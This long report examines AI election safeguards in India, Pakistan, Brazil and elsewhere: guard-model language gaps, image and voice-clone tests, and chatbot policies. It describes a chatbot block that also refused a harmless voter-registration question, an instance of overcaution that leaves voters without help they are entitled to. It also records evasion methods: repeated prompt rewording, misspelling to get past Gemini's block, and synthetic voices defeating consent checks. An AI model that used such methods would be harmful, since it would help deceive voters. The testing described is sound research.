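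All three guard models also flagged fewer harmless posts in Hindi than in any other language, so a company that measured only wrongful blocking would conclude that it treated Hindi speakers best. The larger of two versions of Qwen3Guard, a Chinese guard model, did much better than the smaller one in nine languages, but not in Hindi or Arabic. Filters can catch harmful posts in romanised Hindi, since an older type of toxicity classifier missed only 19 percent of them, but it also flagged 58 percent of the harmless ones.

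The toxicity classifier's results also show why one threshold can't work for every language. Its typical score for a harmless case was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a threshold of 0.5 for both languages, it missed 54 percent of hateful cases in French and 25 percent in Portuguese, but it wrongly flagged more harmless cases in Portuguese.

There are reasons to discount these results somewhat. Sabadin founded and runs a company that sells a different approach to detecting harm, and his co-authors are connected with it. The guard models are meant to judge requests to chatbots, but here they judged hate speech. Tests of whole models have found smaller differences. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), in which human reviewers checked models' answers, found that safeguards in other languages tended to be only slightly weaker than in English.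 Protection was weakest against deliberate attempts to get round it, which a campaign that wants a forbidden picture is likely to make.

Researchers have started to build filters for the neglected languages. For *IndicGuard* (2026), Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues trained a model on about 25,000 examples in each of ten Indian languages, and it consistently outperformed CultureGuard, an earlier multilingual filter. But most of the text came from Google Translate and differs from how people write, so the model could do worse on real messages, particularly those that mix Hindi and English. *CREST* (2025) describes a method that doesn't need training data in every language. It trains a classifier on 13 widely used languages and relies on their similarity to others to cover 100.

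This research shows that a filter can work well in English or Spanish and poorly in Telugu. It does not measure how well filters catch election deception, such as fake polling dates.

### Tests of image generators before the Indian election

Testers easily got election fakes from image generators in English. In 2023 the British company Logically asked Midjourney, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion for pictures that would support false stories about elections in India, the United States and Britain. The three tools accepted more than 85 percent of the prompts, according to Logically's *New Research Reveals Scale of Threat Posed by AI-generated Images*. One of the false stories about India was that parties were hacking voting machines. The aggregator CryptoRank reported that all three tools accepted a prompt linking the Congress party, India's main opposition, to militants in Kashmir.

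The Next Web described only a few refusals in *Generative AI could undermine upcoming elections in US and India, startup warns* (2023), all from the American part of the test. Midjourney and DALL·E 2 rejected requests involving the financier George Soros, the politician Nancy Pelosi and the announcement of a new pandemic, while Stable Diffusion accepted every request.

Logically's 85 percent figure is the share of prompts the tools accepted. Logically conceded that most of the pictures were poor, so the figure overstates how many usable fakes the tools made. The company also had a commercial interest in the problem, having fact-checked for organizations including Facebook and India's election commission.

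Such pictures were circulating in a real Indian campaign by late 2023, when Telangana, a southern state where most people speak Telugu, elected a new assembly. Saini, writing for the Indian fact-checking outlet BOOM, found AI images of the state's leading politicians on X, Facebook and Instagram. Most simply flattered a candidate. One set showed K. Chandrashekhar Rao, then the chief minister, eating with schoolchildren. The caption offered it to people who had missed him at the launch of a school breakfast scheme, though Rao had not attended the launch.

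A filter that detects harmful scenes could not have stopped that picture, because a politician having breakfast with children is harmless. The deception was in the caption, which the user added afterwards. Only a block on Rao's name or face would have prevented it.

An account that had posted some of the Telangana pictures said it made them with Microsoft's Image Creator, which ran on OpenAI's DALL·E 3. When Saini tried the tool, it refused prompts that named Prime Minister Narendra Modi, but he could consistently get it to produce recognisable pictures of Modi. The tool evidently blocked Modi's name, but its check of the finished picture did not stop his face. Saini reported the problem to Microsoft, which told him that it took immediate action on such reports and that repeat offenders might lose access.

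### The American comparison

In February 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, ran a more careful test on the US election. Its researchers wrote 40 prompts, half for damaging pictures of Joe Biden or Donald Trump and half for pictures suggesting fraud or intimidation at the polls. They tried each prompt on four tools, 160 runs in all. If a tool refused or produced something unconvincing, they reworded the prompt up to five times.

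A run counted as a failure if the picture matched the request and at least two of three researchers agreed that it looked real and could mislead people. The tools failed in 41 percent of the runs.

| Tool | Candidates | Voting | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Microsoft's Image Creator | 0% | 75% | 38% |
| DreamStudio (Stability AI) | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| ChatGPT Plus | 0% | 55% | 28% |

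The candidate figure for DreamStudio follows from its other two.

Logically counted every prompt a tool accepted, whereas CCDH counted only convincing pictures but allowed itself several attempts. CCDH's 41 percent therefore does not mean that filters had improved since Logically's test. DreamStudio, for example, rarely refused anything but scored better than Midjourney in CCDH's test because many of its pictures had obvious errors.

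In CCDH's tests, ChatGPT Plus and Image Creator produced no misleading pictures of either candidate, but produced them in more than half of the runs about voting. A filter can recognise a short list of famous people, but it is much harder to write one for ballots in a rubbish skip or armed men outside a polling station, since news photographs and film scenes look the same. These fakes need no local politician and would work in any of the five countries with small changes of setting, but CCDH did not test them outside the United States.

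### Whether Modi, Gandhi and Prabowo had the same protection

Image Creator offers the closest comparison between the protection of American and Indian politicians. In January 2024 Saini got it to produce Modi's face. A month later CCDH made 20 requests for pictures of Biden or Trump, with several rewordings of each, and got no misleading images. This suggests weaker protection for Modi but does not prove it. Microsoft may have improved the filter in between, perhaps because of Saini's report. Saini had also asked for an innocuous scene, while CCDH asked for damaging ones. The filter had not always blocked pictures of American politicians, since Reddit users had posted some made with Image Creator in September 2023.

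The only candidates whose images Midjourney publicly promised to block in 2024 were Biden and Trump. It seems to have announced nothing similar for Modi, for Rahul Gandhi of the Congress party, or for Prabowo, whose supporters made his campaign cartoon with the tool. BOOM (2023) had already warned its readers about Midjourney a year before India voted, in a newsletter on realistic fake pictures of figures such as Modi and Vladimir Putin.

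Even so, American voters gained little from Midjourney's promise. CCDH's *Fake Image Factories II* reported that, in tests later in 2024, Midjourney still produced misleading pictures of Biden and Trump in half of the attempts. The study added European politicians but none from Asia, Africa or Latin America.

OpenAI's rule, as written, was broader. DALL·E was supposed to decline any request to depict a real person, which would have covered all three men and a provincial candidate in South Africa. No public test appears to have checked whether it recognised Prabowo as reliably as Trump.

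### Meta AI and pictures of Indian Muslims

In June 2024, the month India finished voting, Meta introduced Meta AI, an assistant that could generate images, to WhatsApp, Instagram and Messenger in India. By September, AI-generated images of Muslim men putting rocks on railway tracks were circulating on X and Facebook. They illustrated "rail jihad", a conspiracy theory that blames Muslims for train accidents.

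Rebelo (2024), in *Meta AI’s Text-To-Image Feature Weaponised In India To Generate Harmful Imagery*, collected pictures of this kind for BOOM and found Meta AI's watermark on about 58 percent of them. She and a researcher, Himanshu Panday, then used a vision model to work out prompts that could have produced the pictures. They added one-line hateful requests and versions of the prompts that named the religions involved, then entered all 240 prompts.

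| Tool | Prompts accepted |
|---|---|
| Meta AI | 92% |
| Adobe Firefly | 92% |
| ChatGPT | 90% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 71% |
| Google Gemini | 4% |

The percentages are consistent with 48 prompts for each tool, so the difference between Meta AI and ChatGPT is a single prompt. Rebelo singled out Meta AI because it produced the most photorealistic pictures from the simplest requests.

Google paused all pictures of people in February 2024, after Gemini drew historical figures inaccurately. The pause stopped almost every hateful picture in the test, but it also blocked harmless requests, such as a teacher's request for a drawing of a classroom with children in it. Gemini's result therefore does not show that Google had a better classifier.

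Many of the prompts contained no abusive words. In a request for a Muslim man placing a stone on a railway track, the hatred comes from what Indian viewers already associate with the scene. Kiran Garimella, a researcher at Rutgers University, told Rebelo that the pictures were "fear speech", which portrays a group as a threat without insulting it. Sabadin and colleagues found that guard models are weak at detecting this kind of hate in text. Checking the finished picture may not help either. As of June 2026, OpenAI's Moderation API can check images for violence, self-harm and sexual content, but it checks only text for hate and harassment.

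Meta told BOOM that it had reviewed the pictures and that they did not violate its policies. If so, even a filter that enforced those policies perfectly would have let them through. One Facebook page that sexualised Muslim women and had 45,000 followers did disappear after Rebelo contacted Meta.

AI-made anti-Muslim imagery became common in India only after the 2024 general election. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI-Generated Imagery and the New Frontier of Islamophobia in India* (2025) examined 297 accounts with a record of posting hateful content and found 1,326 such posts between May 2023 and May 2025. Few appeared before June 2024, when the number began to rise sharply. Later campaigns used such imagery. In September 2025, for example, the Assam branch of the ruling BJP posted an AI video claiming that the state would become 90 percent Muslim if the party lost the coming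 election.

That example comes from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), which also argues that AI tools lack adequate safeguards "especially in local languages". The claim is plausible, but the report's evidence on image tools appears to come from BOOM's investigation, and the prompts BOOM published were in English. A better test would enter the same picture requests in English, Hindi and Telugu and compare the refusals, which none of the image tests described here did.

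### Image tools in late 2026

Google's filters have changed the most since BOOM's test. Days before Assam and Kerala voted on 9 April 2026, two fake photographs of Modi on the campaign trail spread on X. One showed him sitting with women workers in front of a large camera crew, and the other showed him holding coconuts in traditional Kerala dress. Opposition politicians shared them as evidence that he staged his encounters with voters. Chowdhury (2026), in *AI Images Of PM Modi's Campaign Trail Shared As Staged Photos*, ran both through Google's detector, which identified them as created or edited with Google's AI. Two pictures are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that Google, which once refused to draw anybody, now has tools that can depict a serving prime minister during an election.

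OpenAI has also relaxed its approach. DALL·E used to decline all requests to depict real people, whereas OpenAI's current rule prohibits only confusing likenesses made without consent. The change benefits artists and satirists but makes filtering harder, because software can compare a face with a list but cannot predict what caption the user will add. The Modi pictures might have been taken as jokes about politicians and photographers if nobody had presented them as real.

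Since 20 February 2026, Indian law has required services that let users create synthetic media to take "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" against unlawful content, including deceptive portrayals of real people and events. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate reports that experts doubt whether the government can extend these rules to AI tools in this way, and it fears that companies will block lawful satire to protect themselves. The rules had been in force for less than seven weeks when the pictures of Modi appeared.

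No public test seems to have run the same election prompts through the 2026 versions of these tools in India, Indonesia or the other three countries, so a ranking like CCDH's is not possible. A repeat test would probably produce fewer failed images that had to be discounted. Logically found most of its test images unconvincing in 2023, and DreamStudio scored better in 2024 because of its errors. The fake photograph of Modi with the workers still had garbled writing on a clapperboard, but a member of parliament posted it as genuine.

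## Voice cloning and the Pakistani election

An image generator can draw a famous politician from a written request alone because its training data included photographs of him. A voice-cloning tool usually needs a recording from the customer, so the company can check whose voice it is before any fake exists. In Pakistan, the best-known voice clone of the campaign imitated a jailed politician. His party made it, basing the speech on notes that it said he had supplied.

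### From a recording to a clone

The customer uploads a recording of someone speaking. Two minutes can be enough, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate used samples of about that length, each from a single public video, when it tested cloning tools in 2024. Software converts the sample into a set of numbers that describe the voice, including its pitch, timbre and accent. The customer then types a script, and a speech model trained on many speakers turns it into speech with those characteristics.

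ElevenLabs can first check customers when they sign up. The company's *An update on our preparation for elections* says that contact and payment details help the company block accounts linked to fraud or to "high-risk geographies". But these details identify the person paying, who may have no connection with the speaker.

Some companies next check for consent by asking for a recording of the speaker reading a particular statement, which a customer who has only old speeches cannot supply. A company can also compare the sample with a list of blocked voices and refuse close matches, but if the filter is too strict, it turns away people who merely sound like a politician. A filter can then check the script, but the words "do not vote" do not show whether the politician really wants a boycott.

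If a fake still circulates, ElevenLabs may be able to trace it to an account, but only if the company learns of the clip and its software produced it. Since June 2023, ElevenLabs has also offered a free detector, the AI Speech Classifier, which estimates whether a clip came from its tools.

### Imran Khan's speech from jail

Imran Khan, a former cricket captain, became prime minister in 2018 and lost office in a no-confidence vote in April 2022. He had been in jail since August 2023, and his party, PTI, said the authorities would not let it hold public rallies. News organisations were under pressure too. In Dawn's *Deepfakes, real resistance*, a Pakistani journalist recalled instructions "from on high" not to broadcast Khan's face or speeches.

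On the night of 17 December 2023, PTI streamed a five-hour online rally on Facebook, X and YouTube that ended with a four-minute speech in Khan's voice. According to Dawn's *Ex-PM Imran uses AI voice clone to campaign from jail* (2023), the party said that Khan had sent a shorthand script through his lawyers. Others expanded it in his style of speaking and used an ElevenLabs tool to turn it into audio. The Nation's *In the "Year of Elections," Is AI on the Ballot?* explains that the team had supplied a selection of his past speeches to create the voice.

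The speech played over old footage and still images, and a caption occasionally identified it as the "AI voice of Imran Khan based on his notes". More than 4.5 million people watched the rally, although social media was restricted for seven hours that night. Few could have mistaken the speech for a live address. A business manager in Lahore said it "wasn't very convincing" and that the grammar was strange.

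A sign-up check would probably not have stopped PTI. Its social media chief, Jibran Ilyas, lived in the United States and discussed the clone openly with reporters. ElevenLabs' terms prohibited impersonation, but it is debatable whether a labelled speech based on the speaker's own notes counts as impersonation. Khan's X account kept posting AI voice messages before the election, and there is no sign that ElevenLabs intervened, although the press had named its tool in December.

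### The fake boycott

On the evening of 7 February 2024, the day before the vote, another recording in Khan's voice spread on X and Facebook. The voice complained of arrests and the party's loss of its election symbol, both real grievances, and then said PTI would boycott the election. One copy on X had 172,200 views, according to Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani fact-checking site.

PTI called the recording fake the same day. Khan's account also posted a genuine video, filmed before his arrest, in which he urged people to vote. By then, Pakistanis had been hearing a cloned version of Khan's voice for seven weeks, so a slightly mechanical message supposedly from his cell may have seemed less suspicious than it would have before December.

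Fact-checkers agreed that the recording was false but were less certain how it was made. For Logically Facts' *Imran Khan's PTI to boycott polls?* (2024), an audio specialist pointed to flat intonation, unnatural "s" and "t" sounds, and background noise apparently added afterwards. Researchers at an Indian university also ran four detection models on the clip and concluded with high confidence that it was AI-made. In Gandhi's *AI Voice Clone Of Imran Khan Falsely Claims He Is Boycotting Polls* (2024), a different detector put the likelihood of AI at only 59 percent. Soch Fact Check could not examine the clip independently and called it "likely AI-generated". Added noise and compression can hide the traces that detectors rely on.

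Nobody has established which tool produced the recording. The AI Incident Database entry *Alleged Deepfake Audio of Imran Khan Calls for Election Boycott* lists the developer as "Unknown". PTI's earlier use of ElevenLabs is not evidence of what its opponents used. ElevenLabs' own detector might have helped settle the question, but none of the three fact-checks reports a result from it.

Several other fakes carried the same message that week:

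- The Express Tribune reported that a video of Basharat Raja, a PTI-backed candidate, relaying boycott orders from Khan had nearly 130,000 views on X. Soch Fact Check traced it to a genuine video in which he asked people to vote for him.
- An AI-generated video showed Yasmin Rashid supporting the boycott. According to Soch Fact Check's *Yasmin Rashid's video announcing PTI's boycott of 2024 elections is AI-generated*, she was in police custody at a hospital and was still standing against former prime minister Nawaz Sharif.
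- Goel (2024), writing for Logically Facts, found a fake voiceover on a video of Sher Afzal Marwat, a senior PTI official.

Global Voices reported in *Pakistan's general elections* (2024) that Sharif's party, PML-N, was also a target. These examples show the limits of any list of famous voices. A company might think to protect Khan and Sharif, but Raja was one of thousands of candidates.

### The shutdown and the victory speech

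The polling-day shutdown covered social media as well as mobile services. According to Freedom House, the government had never before suspended them on the day of a general election. The Sindh High Court had ordered the authorities to keep the internet running. Many voters could not find their polling stations because the official service sent the details by text message.

The boycott fakes had already circulated the evening before the shutdown, which then made it harder for people who had heard them to see PTI's denial. Global Voices reported that internet providers had also blocked two PTI websites and the fact-checking news site Fact Focus in the week before the vote. No one seems to have measured whether the fakes kept voters at home. Candidates aligned with PTI won more seats than any other group, but the fakes could still have affected turnout.

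Within two days of the vote, PTI released a victory speech in Khan's cloned voice. The video lasted about a minute and again used old footage. According to The New York Times' *Imran Khan's 'Victory Speech' From Jail Shows A.I.'s Peril and Promise* (2024), it carried a disclaimer that AI had produced it, and the party said such speeches were based on notes Khan had passed to his lawyers. Sloan (2024), in *Things are absolutely bonkers in Pakistan right now*, writes that the voice in the videos that began in December came from ElevenLabs.

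Khan's cloned voice said that PTI had won "with a two-thirds majority". In the official results, which PTI disputed, its candidates won the most seats but not a majority. Viewers knew from the label that the voice was artificial, but they had no way to tell whether Khan had chosen those words or whether the claim was true.

There is less evidence about what the platforms did. Gandhi's fact-check, published the day after the vote, still linked to a copy of the boycott recording on X, which suggests X had not removed it. The Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani advocacy group, studied 225 posts from TikTok, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X between November 2023 and March 2024. It concluded in *DRF's report records rampant harmful content spread on platforms* (2024) that the platforms had not prepared well enough to moderate the election and treated violations in Pakistan differently from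 those in richer countries.

Of the 225 posts, 163 were gendered disinformation, including many aimed at Maryam Nawaz, a PML-N leader and Sharif's daughter. The foundation also reported a rise in deepfake images of women in politics and journalism. Blocking clones of politicians' voices would not have stopped these images. The posts are not a random sample, so they can't show how common such material was. The summary also does not give the share that platforms removed.

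### ElevenLabs' list of blocked voices

ElevenLabs introduced a no-go list in early 2024 to stop customers from cloning the voices of candidates for president or prime minister. The list first covered American and British candidates, and the company said it was working to add other languages and elections. The United States and Britain were not due to vote for months, while Pakistan's election was imminent or already over.

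Khan might not have qualified even if ElevenLabs had started with Pakistan, because the courts had disqualified him from standing and he was not a candidate in the ordinary sense. Yet his voice could do more than any other politician's to persuade PTI's supporters to stay at home.

Shortly before the US election in November 2024, ElevenLabs said the list covered "hundreds of candidates, elected officials, other political figures, and celebrities". It did not name them or say which countries they came from.

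ElevenLabs tightened its rules on campaigning over the same period. In early 2024, it objected to campaigning that involved impersonation, chatbots or robocalls. By 30 April it had banned political advertising without its written approval, and by the autumn it had banned all campaigning and any imitation of candidates or elected officials. A labelled speech asking people to vote for PTI would have broken the autumn rule even with Khan's consent.

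The list of people ElevenLabs screens for no longer depends on a particular election. Its *Strengthening and protecting elections*, published before Brazil's vote in October 2026, says that the company screens uploaded samples for public officials, candidates, celebrities and other widely recognised people, and expands the list as new election cycles begin. It also describes a consent check called Voice CAPTCHA. The user reads a newly generated script aloud, and the software compares the live recording with the uploaded sample, so a customer who has only a politician's old speeches should fail.

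Other measures help people identify a clip after its release. ElevenLabs has begun adding Google's SynthID watermark to its audio, and in Brazil it plans to train members of Comprova, a fact-checking coalition of 42 media organisations, to use its detector. It has also signed an agreement with Brazil's electoral court, its first with a national election authority, which mainly adds voice to the court's information service. ElevenLabs has not described a similar level of local involvement in Pakistan.

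### The test of six cloning tools

The best public evidence on whether such safeguards work is a May 2024 test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Researchers tried to generate audio of eight politicians' voices making each of five false statements, such as that bomb threats had delayed the election or that the politician had misused campaign funds. They tried every combination on six popular tools, for a total of 40 attempts per tool. An attempt counted as a safety failure if the voice was recognisable and at least two researchers agreed that the clip could mislead people.

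| Tool | Asked for a spoken statement | Convincing | Blocked | Unconvincing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | No | 14 | 25 | 1 |
| Veed | Yes | 27 | 0 | 13 |
| Descript | Yes | 34 | 0 | 6 |
| Invideo AI | Yes | 38 | 0 | 2 |
| PlayHT | No | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Speechify | No | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| All tools | | 193 (80%) | 25 (10%) | 22 (9%) |

ElevenLabs' tool blocked all 25 attempts to clone the five American and British politicians (Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Donald Trump, Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer). It blocked none of the 15 attempts to clone Emmanuel Macron, Ursula von der Leyen and Thierry Breton, and 14 of the resulting clips were convincing. The tool could evidently recognise a protected voice, but the company had not yet protected these three.

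The consent checks did worse. Three tools required the speaker to read a set statement, so the researchers used another cloning tool to generate the statement in the politician's voice. They produced convincing fakes in 99 of 120 attempts. Voice CAPTCHA should be harder to fool because the user does not know the script in advance, but someone with a fast enough cloning tool could still try to answer in the politician's voice.

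Written rules alone made little difference. Speechify prohibited making deceptive voice clones without the speaker's consent, yet it produced a convincing fake every time. Invideo AI at first refused the bomb-threat script for two politicians, but complied when the researchers entered the same prompt again.

All eight politicians in the test were Western, so it does not show whether ElevenLabs would have blocked Khan, Narendra Modi or Prabowo Subianto that month. Macron's absence from the list makes it likely that many leaders elsewhere were missing too, but the company might have added Modi first because India was voting. The researchers' published statements are in English, so it is unclear how convincing the tools were in Urdu, Hindi or Indonesian. If they were poor at Urdu, Pakistani voters had some unintended protection.

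The researchers also did not test voice models that people can run on their own computers, where no company checks the sample. They did not report whether any company later banned their accounts. Repeating the test with a dozen South Asian and African politicians, including a few candidates for ordinary parliamentary seats, would answer much of what is still unknown about the list.

### Whether a prisoner can consent

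If ElevenLabs had blocked Khan's voice without exception in December 2023, PTI could not have used the company's tool for the rally. *Deepfakes, real resistance*, by a journalist who did not support the party, called PTI's clone "an example of successful dissent". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told the New York Times that Khan's videos served "a good end" but also weakened people's trust in what they see and hear.

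If a block had prevented PTI from cloning Khan's voice, the party could still have published the notes, asked a colleague to read them or replayed old recordings. Ilyas told The Nation that the aim was to give the audience "the feeling that Imran Khan was there", and none of those substitutes would have done that as well. A block would therefore have been a real loss for a party whose leader could not appear on television, though "silenced" is too strong a word for it.

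Consent is the harder problem, because ElevenLabs could not ask Khan. The evidence that he agreed came from PTI, which had the most to gain from the speech. According to Logically Facts, the party said it had generated the December audio after his lawyers approved it. That makes his consent to the clone plausible but doesn't show that he approved each sentence others wrote from his shorthand.

Khan also could not quickly disown a recording, so when the boycott audio appeared, PTI had to deny it for him. Its denial was credible because the party was still campaigning and had a genuine video of him urging people to vote. But PTI would have issued the same denial if Khan had privately wanted a boycott and party officials had not.

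An absolute block by ElevenLabs would probably not have prevented the fake boycott either, since the other five companies in the 2024 test offered tools that would clone politicians' voices. The block would have restrained the campaign that named its tool and labelled its audio, while people who wanted to deceive voters could have used another company's tool. This is a good reason not to rely on one company's list, but it does not justify accepting a party's word that its leader has agreed to the cloning.

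A narrow exception would be better than either. A company could block political voices by default and allow a prisoner's clone only if a lawyer with access to him supplies signed approval of the exact script and the audio includes a statement that it is synthetic. ElevenLabs' April 2024 rule, which allowed political advertising with written approval, could have accommodated this. Staff abroad would still have to decide which lawyers to trust and how to respond if a government objected. Voice CAPTCHA would not help, because Khan would have needed a microphone and an internet connection in his cell to complete it.

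### Jair Bolsonaro's avatar

Brazil faced a similar case in 2026. Former president Jair Bolsonaro was serving a 27-year sentence under house arrest for leading a coup attempt, and a court had banned him from communicating publicly. On 25 July, an AI avatar with his face and voice addressed the party convention that launched his son Flávio's presidential campaign. It told the audience it was a simulation and asked them to welcome "the person I chose to replace me" (Brito and Magalhaes, 2026, *Brazil's Bolsonaro is barred from this year's election*).

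PTI said Khan had supplied the words, whereas Bolsonaro's lawyer denied that his client had any part in the video. The lawyer wrote that Bolsonaro "did not authorise the use of his image and voice" and could not have done so because he was barred from seeing visitors, according to The Next Web's *Brazil banned Bolsonaro from speaking. His AI avatar spoke anyway* (2026). The lawyer added that Bolsonaro had never objected to his children using his image.

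Bolsonaro's denial that he authorised the video is as hard to verify as PTI's account of Khan's part in his speech. Supreme Court Justice Alexandre de Moraes had warned that authorising the video could seriously violate the terms of the house arrest, so Bolsonaro had good reason to deny it whether or not he had agreed. A company that required proof of consent would have been asking him for evidence that could be used against him. The news reports do not name the tool used to make the avatar, so the case does not show whether ElevenLabs' newer safeguards worked.

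Parties allied with President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva challenged the video under Brazil's ban on synthetic content that favours or harms a candidate in election advertising. Flávio's team replied that it had disclosed the use of AI and harmed nobody. On 1 September the electoral court voted 4–3 not to punish him, according to AP's *Brazil's electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes* (2026). The majority treated the video as part of a private event before his candidacy was official, not as an advertisement for the public.

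In a separate 5–2 vote, the court defined a deepfake in political advertising as realistic synthetic content that creates, reproduces or alters the image, voice or speech of a living, dead or fictional person. The definition, as quoted by AP, does not require deception and makes no exception for labels or consent. A public campaign advertisement in Brazil that used a clone like Khan's would probably count as a deepfake even if it carried PTI's caption.

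## Chatbot answers about elections

Chatbots, unlike voice clones, can mislead voters without anyone intending to deceive them, because a model may answer a sincere question incorrectly. The Munich accord did not cover text, so each developer had to decide for itself how its chatbot should respond to questions about candidates, parties and polling stations.

### Refusing, redirecting and answering

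Suppose a new voter in Cape Town asks a chatbot how to register. The developer could refuse all election questions by using a filter that detects the subject and sends a fixed message in place of the model's answer. The voter can't get a wrong deadline, and the developer won't face a complaint about how its model described a candidate. But she gets no help, even if the model would have answered correctly and the question had nothing to do with party politics.

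The developer can instead redirect the voter to an official source, with a banner in the chat or a link in the reply. This deals with outdated information, because an electoral authority normally updates its website when a deadline moves. It also takes more work, because somebody has to choose a reliable source for each country and keep the link current. The voter still has to find the answer on a site that may not be in her first language, and an electoral authority won't tell her how two parties differ on housing.

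A chatbot that answers election questions is the most useful to a voter, since it can explain the rules in plain language, take follow-up questions and compare manifestos. It also leaves the voter most dependent on the model. Without web search, the model has only its training data, which may be older than the election timetable. With search, the answer depends on the pages it finds. When the chatbot discusses several candidates, it also has to list one of them first.

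### Gemini and Narendra Modi

In February 2024, two months before India began voting, a user on X posted an answer from Gemini, Google's chatbot, to the question of whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that he was "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist", and pointed to his party's Hindu nationalism, its suppression of dissent and its violence towards religious minorities. According to the Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws*, Gemini had reportedly given no clear answer to similar questions about Donald Trump and Xi Jinping.

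Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister for electronics and IT, replied on X that the answer directly violated India's IT Rules and several provisions of the criminal code. The rule he cited requires platforms to restrict what users post, so it did not clearly apply to a chatbot's own answer. Prateek Waghre, head of the Indian digital rights group Internet Freedom Foundation, had long objected that the rule was vague and that the government had never explained how much effort it expected from platforms.

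Google said that it had "worked quickly to address this issue" and that Gemini might be unreliable on current events and politics. Chandrasekhar replied that unreliability did not exempt platforms from the law. In early March the government told technology firms to get its permission before releasing new AI models in India, then clarified after a backlash that it meant large companies, not start-ups.

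Google's *Supporting the 2024 Indian General Election*, published on 12 March 2024, set out limits on the election questions that Gemini would answer. Indian users who asked about a party, candidate or politician got a message that Gemini was "still learning how to answer this question" and a suggestion to try Google Search. TechCrunch reported that the block was already live in the United States and was being extended to all major countries with elections in the coming months. Google had not yet supplied a list, but these countries presumably included South Africa and Mexico, and not Pakistan or Indonesia, which had already voted.

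The block could be evaded and was too broad. TechCrunch got answers by misspelling words in its questions, which suggests that the filter relied at least partly on matching names. Such a filter might also miss names in other scripts or informal spellings, but TechCrunch did not report trying any. Tech Monitor got the fixed message even when it asked how to register to vote in the UK.

### Caution or pressure

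Google's general block on election questions was probably a precaution. Engadget's *Google’s Gemini will steer clear of election talk in India* pointed out that Google had already announced similar limits in December 2023, before anyone had publicly asked Gemini about Modi. The block reached American users first, and Google would have had no reason to stop answering questions about Joe Biden if it only wanted to calm the Indian government. Google announced the block in India just before the authorities published the election dates. That was also a few weeks after the minister's accusation and a few days after the permission rule, and the row may have made Google more willing to apply the block strictly in India.

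Google's correction of the Modi answer is more likely to have been a case of yielding to pressure. The answer reported an accusation and attributed it to critics, as a newspaper could have done. It was fair to complain that the chatbot treated Modi differently from Trump and Xi, but Google could have fixed that by answering all three questions. Google did not explain what it had changed.

Whatever Google's motive, the Indian government got a chatbot that answered fewer questions, without proving its legal case. Indian voters lost only a little, since they could still find criticism of Modi through a search engine. But they lost more than American voters did, because no American minister had just threatened Google with criminal law over an answer about the head of government.

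### Anthropic's tests before the 2024 elections

Anthropic let Claude answer election questions and tried to find its mistakes beforehand through policy vulnerability testing, in which outside experts question the model. Anthropic's *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (2024) divides this testing into three stages.

In the planning stage, the company and the experts choose what to test, such as questions about voting procedure, equal treatment of candidates, or attempts to produce disinformation. The experts then write prompts and try each one several times, starting with what an ordinary voter might ask and moving on to deliberate misuse. They record the answers and compare them with the company's policy. In the review stage, both sides discuss the failures and decide which to fix first. One of the partners was Isabelle Frances-Wright of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD),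 a research group that studies extremism and disinformation.

Anthropic's sample test questions include one from a Cape Town resident who wants to register for South Africa's election and one about acceptable voter ID in Ohio. Experts wrote the correct answer to each factual question and compared Claude's answer with it. They found that an earlier version of Claude sometimes gave wrong or outdated information about registration and voting requirements because it had no internet access.

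South Africans had good reason to worry about outdated answers, because the Claude 3 models had a stated knowledge cut-off of August 2023, nine months before South Africa voted. Anthropic came up with about ten remedies and described two in detail. It added the cut-off date to Claude's standing instructions so that answers could include a warning that the information might be old, and during training it rewarded answers that referred people to authoritative sources.

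To test these remedies on a larger scale, Anthropic had a language model write hundreds more questions in the style of the experts' questions. It published results for one set of more than 700 questions about how European Parliament elections work. References to the cut-off date improved by 47.2 percent and referrals to authoritative sources by 10.4 percent. Staff read 64 of the machine-written questions and judged 89 percent of them relevant.

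Anthropic has not published results from the tests it ran before the votes in India, South Africa and Mexico. The only public record of the South African tests is one question, without Claude's answer. All three countries had finished voting by the time the European figures came out on 6 June.

The redirects also mostly served users in the United States and Europe. In its review of the year, Anthropic named only American, EU, British and French sources. It mentioned "other geographies" but named no electoral authority in Asia, Africa or Latin America. Its daily testing covered only the American election. Anthropic had used an imaginary South African user to improve the product, but real users in South Africa may never have seen its links to official sources.

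### Claude's 2026 results

In April 2026, Anthropic ran a larger test, giving Claude 600 election prompts. Half were harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign content or civic education. An appropriate response meant refusing the harmful requests and helping with the legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8 percent of the time, or with about one mistake in 600 prompts.

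Claude did less well in long conversations. Anthropic simulated influence operations in which a user works towards a forbidden result step by step, and Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90 percent. These figures are more informative than those for outright requests for misinformation, because someone running a real operation would be more likely to work step by step.

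Anthropic also tested for the first time whether its models could plan and run an influence campaign without a person prompting each step. With their safeguards on, the latest models refused nearly every task. When Anthropic removed the safeguards to measure raw ability, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview each completed more than half of the tasks, although the company judged that they would still need substantial human direction.

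These results don't measure whether Claude gives voters correct information. The nearest measure is how often it searches the web instead of relying on its memory. Anthropic says it ran such tests on elections around the world, but it gives figures only for the American midterms, where Opus 4.7 searched in response to 92 percent of more than 600 questions and Sonnet 4.6 in response to 95 percent. Searching allows Claude to give a current answer, but it may still read the wrong page. Anthropic also did not break down the 600-prompt test by country or language, which matters because safety filters often perform worse in languages other than English.

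For the US midterms, Claude shows a banner directing voters to TurboVote, a non-partisan service, and Anthropic planned a similar banner for Brazil's election in October. Brazil is the only country outside the United States and Europe for which the company has announced such a plan.

### Brazil's ban on ranking candidates

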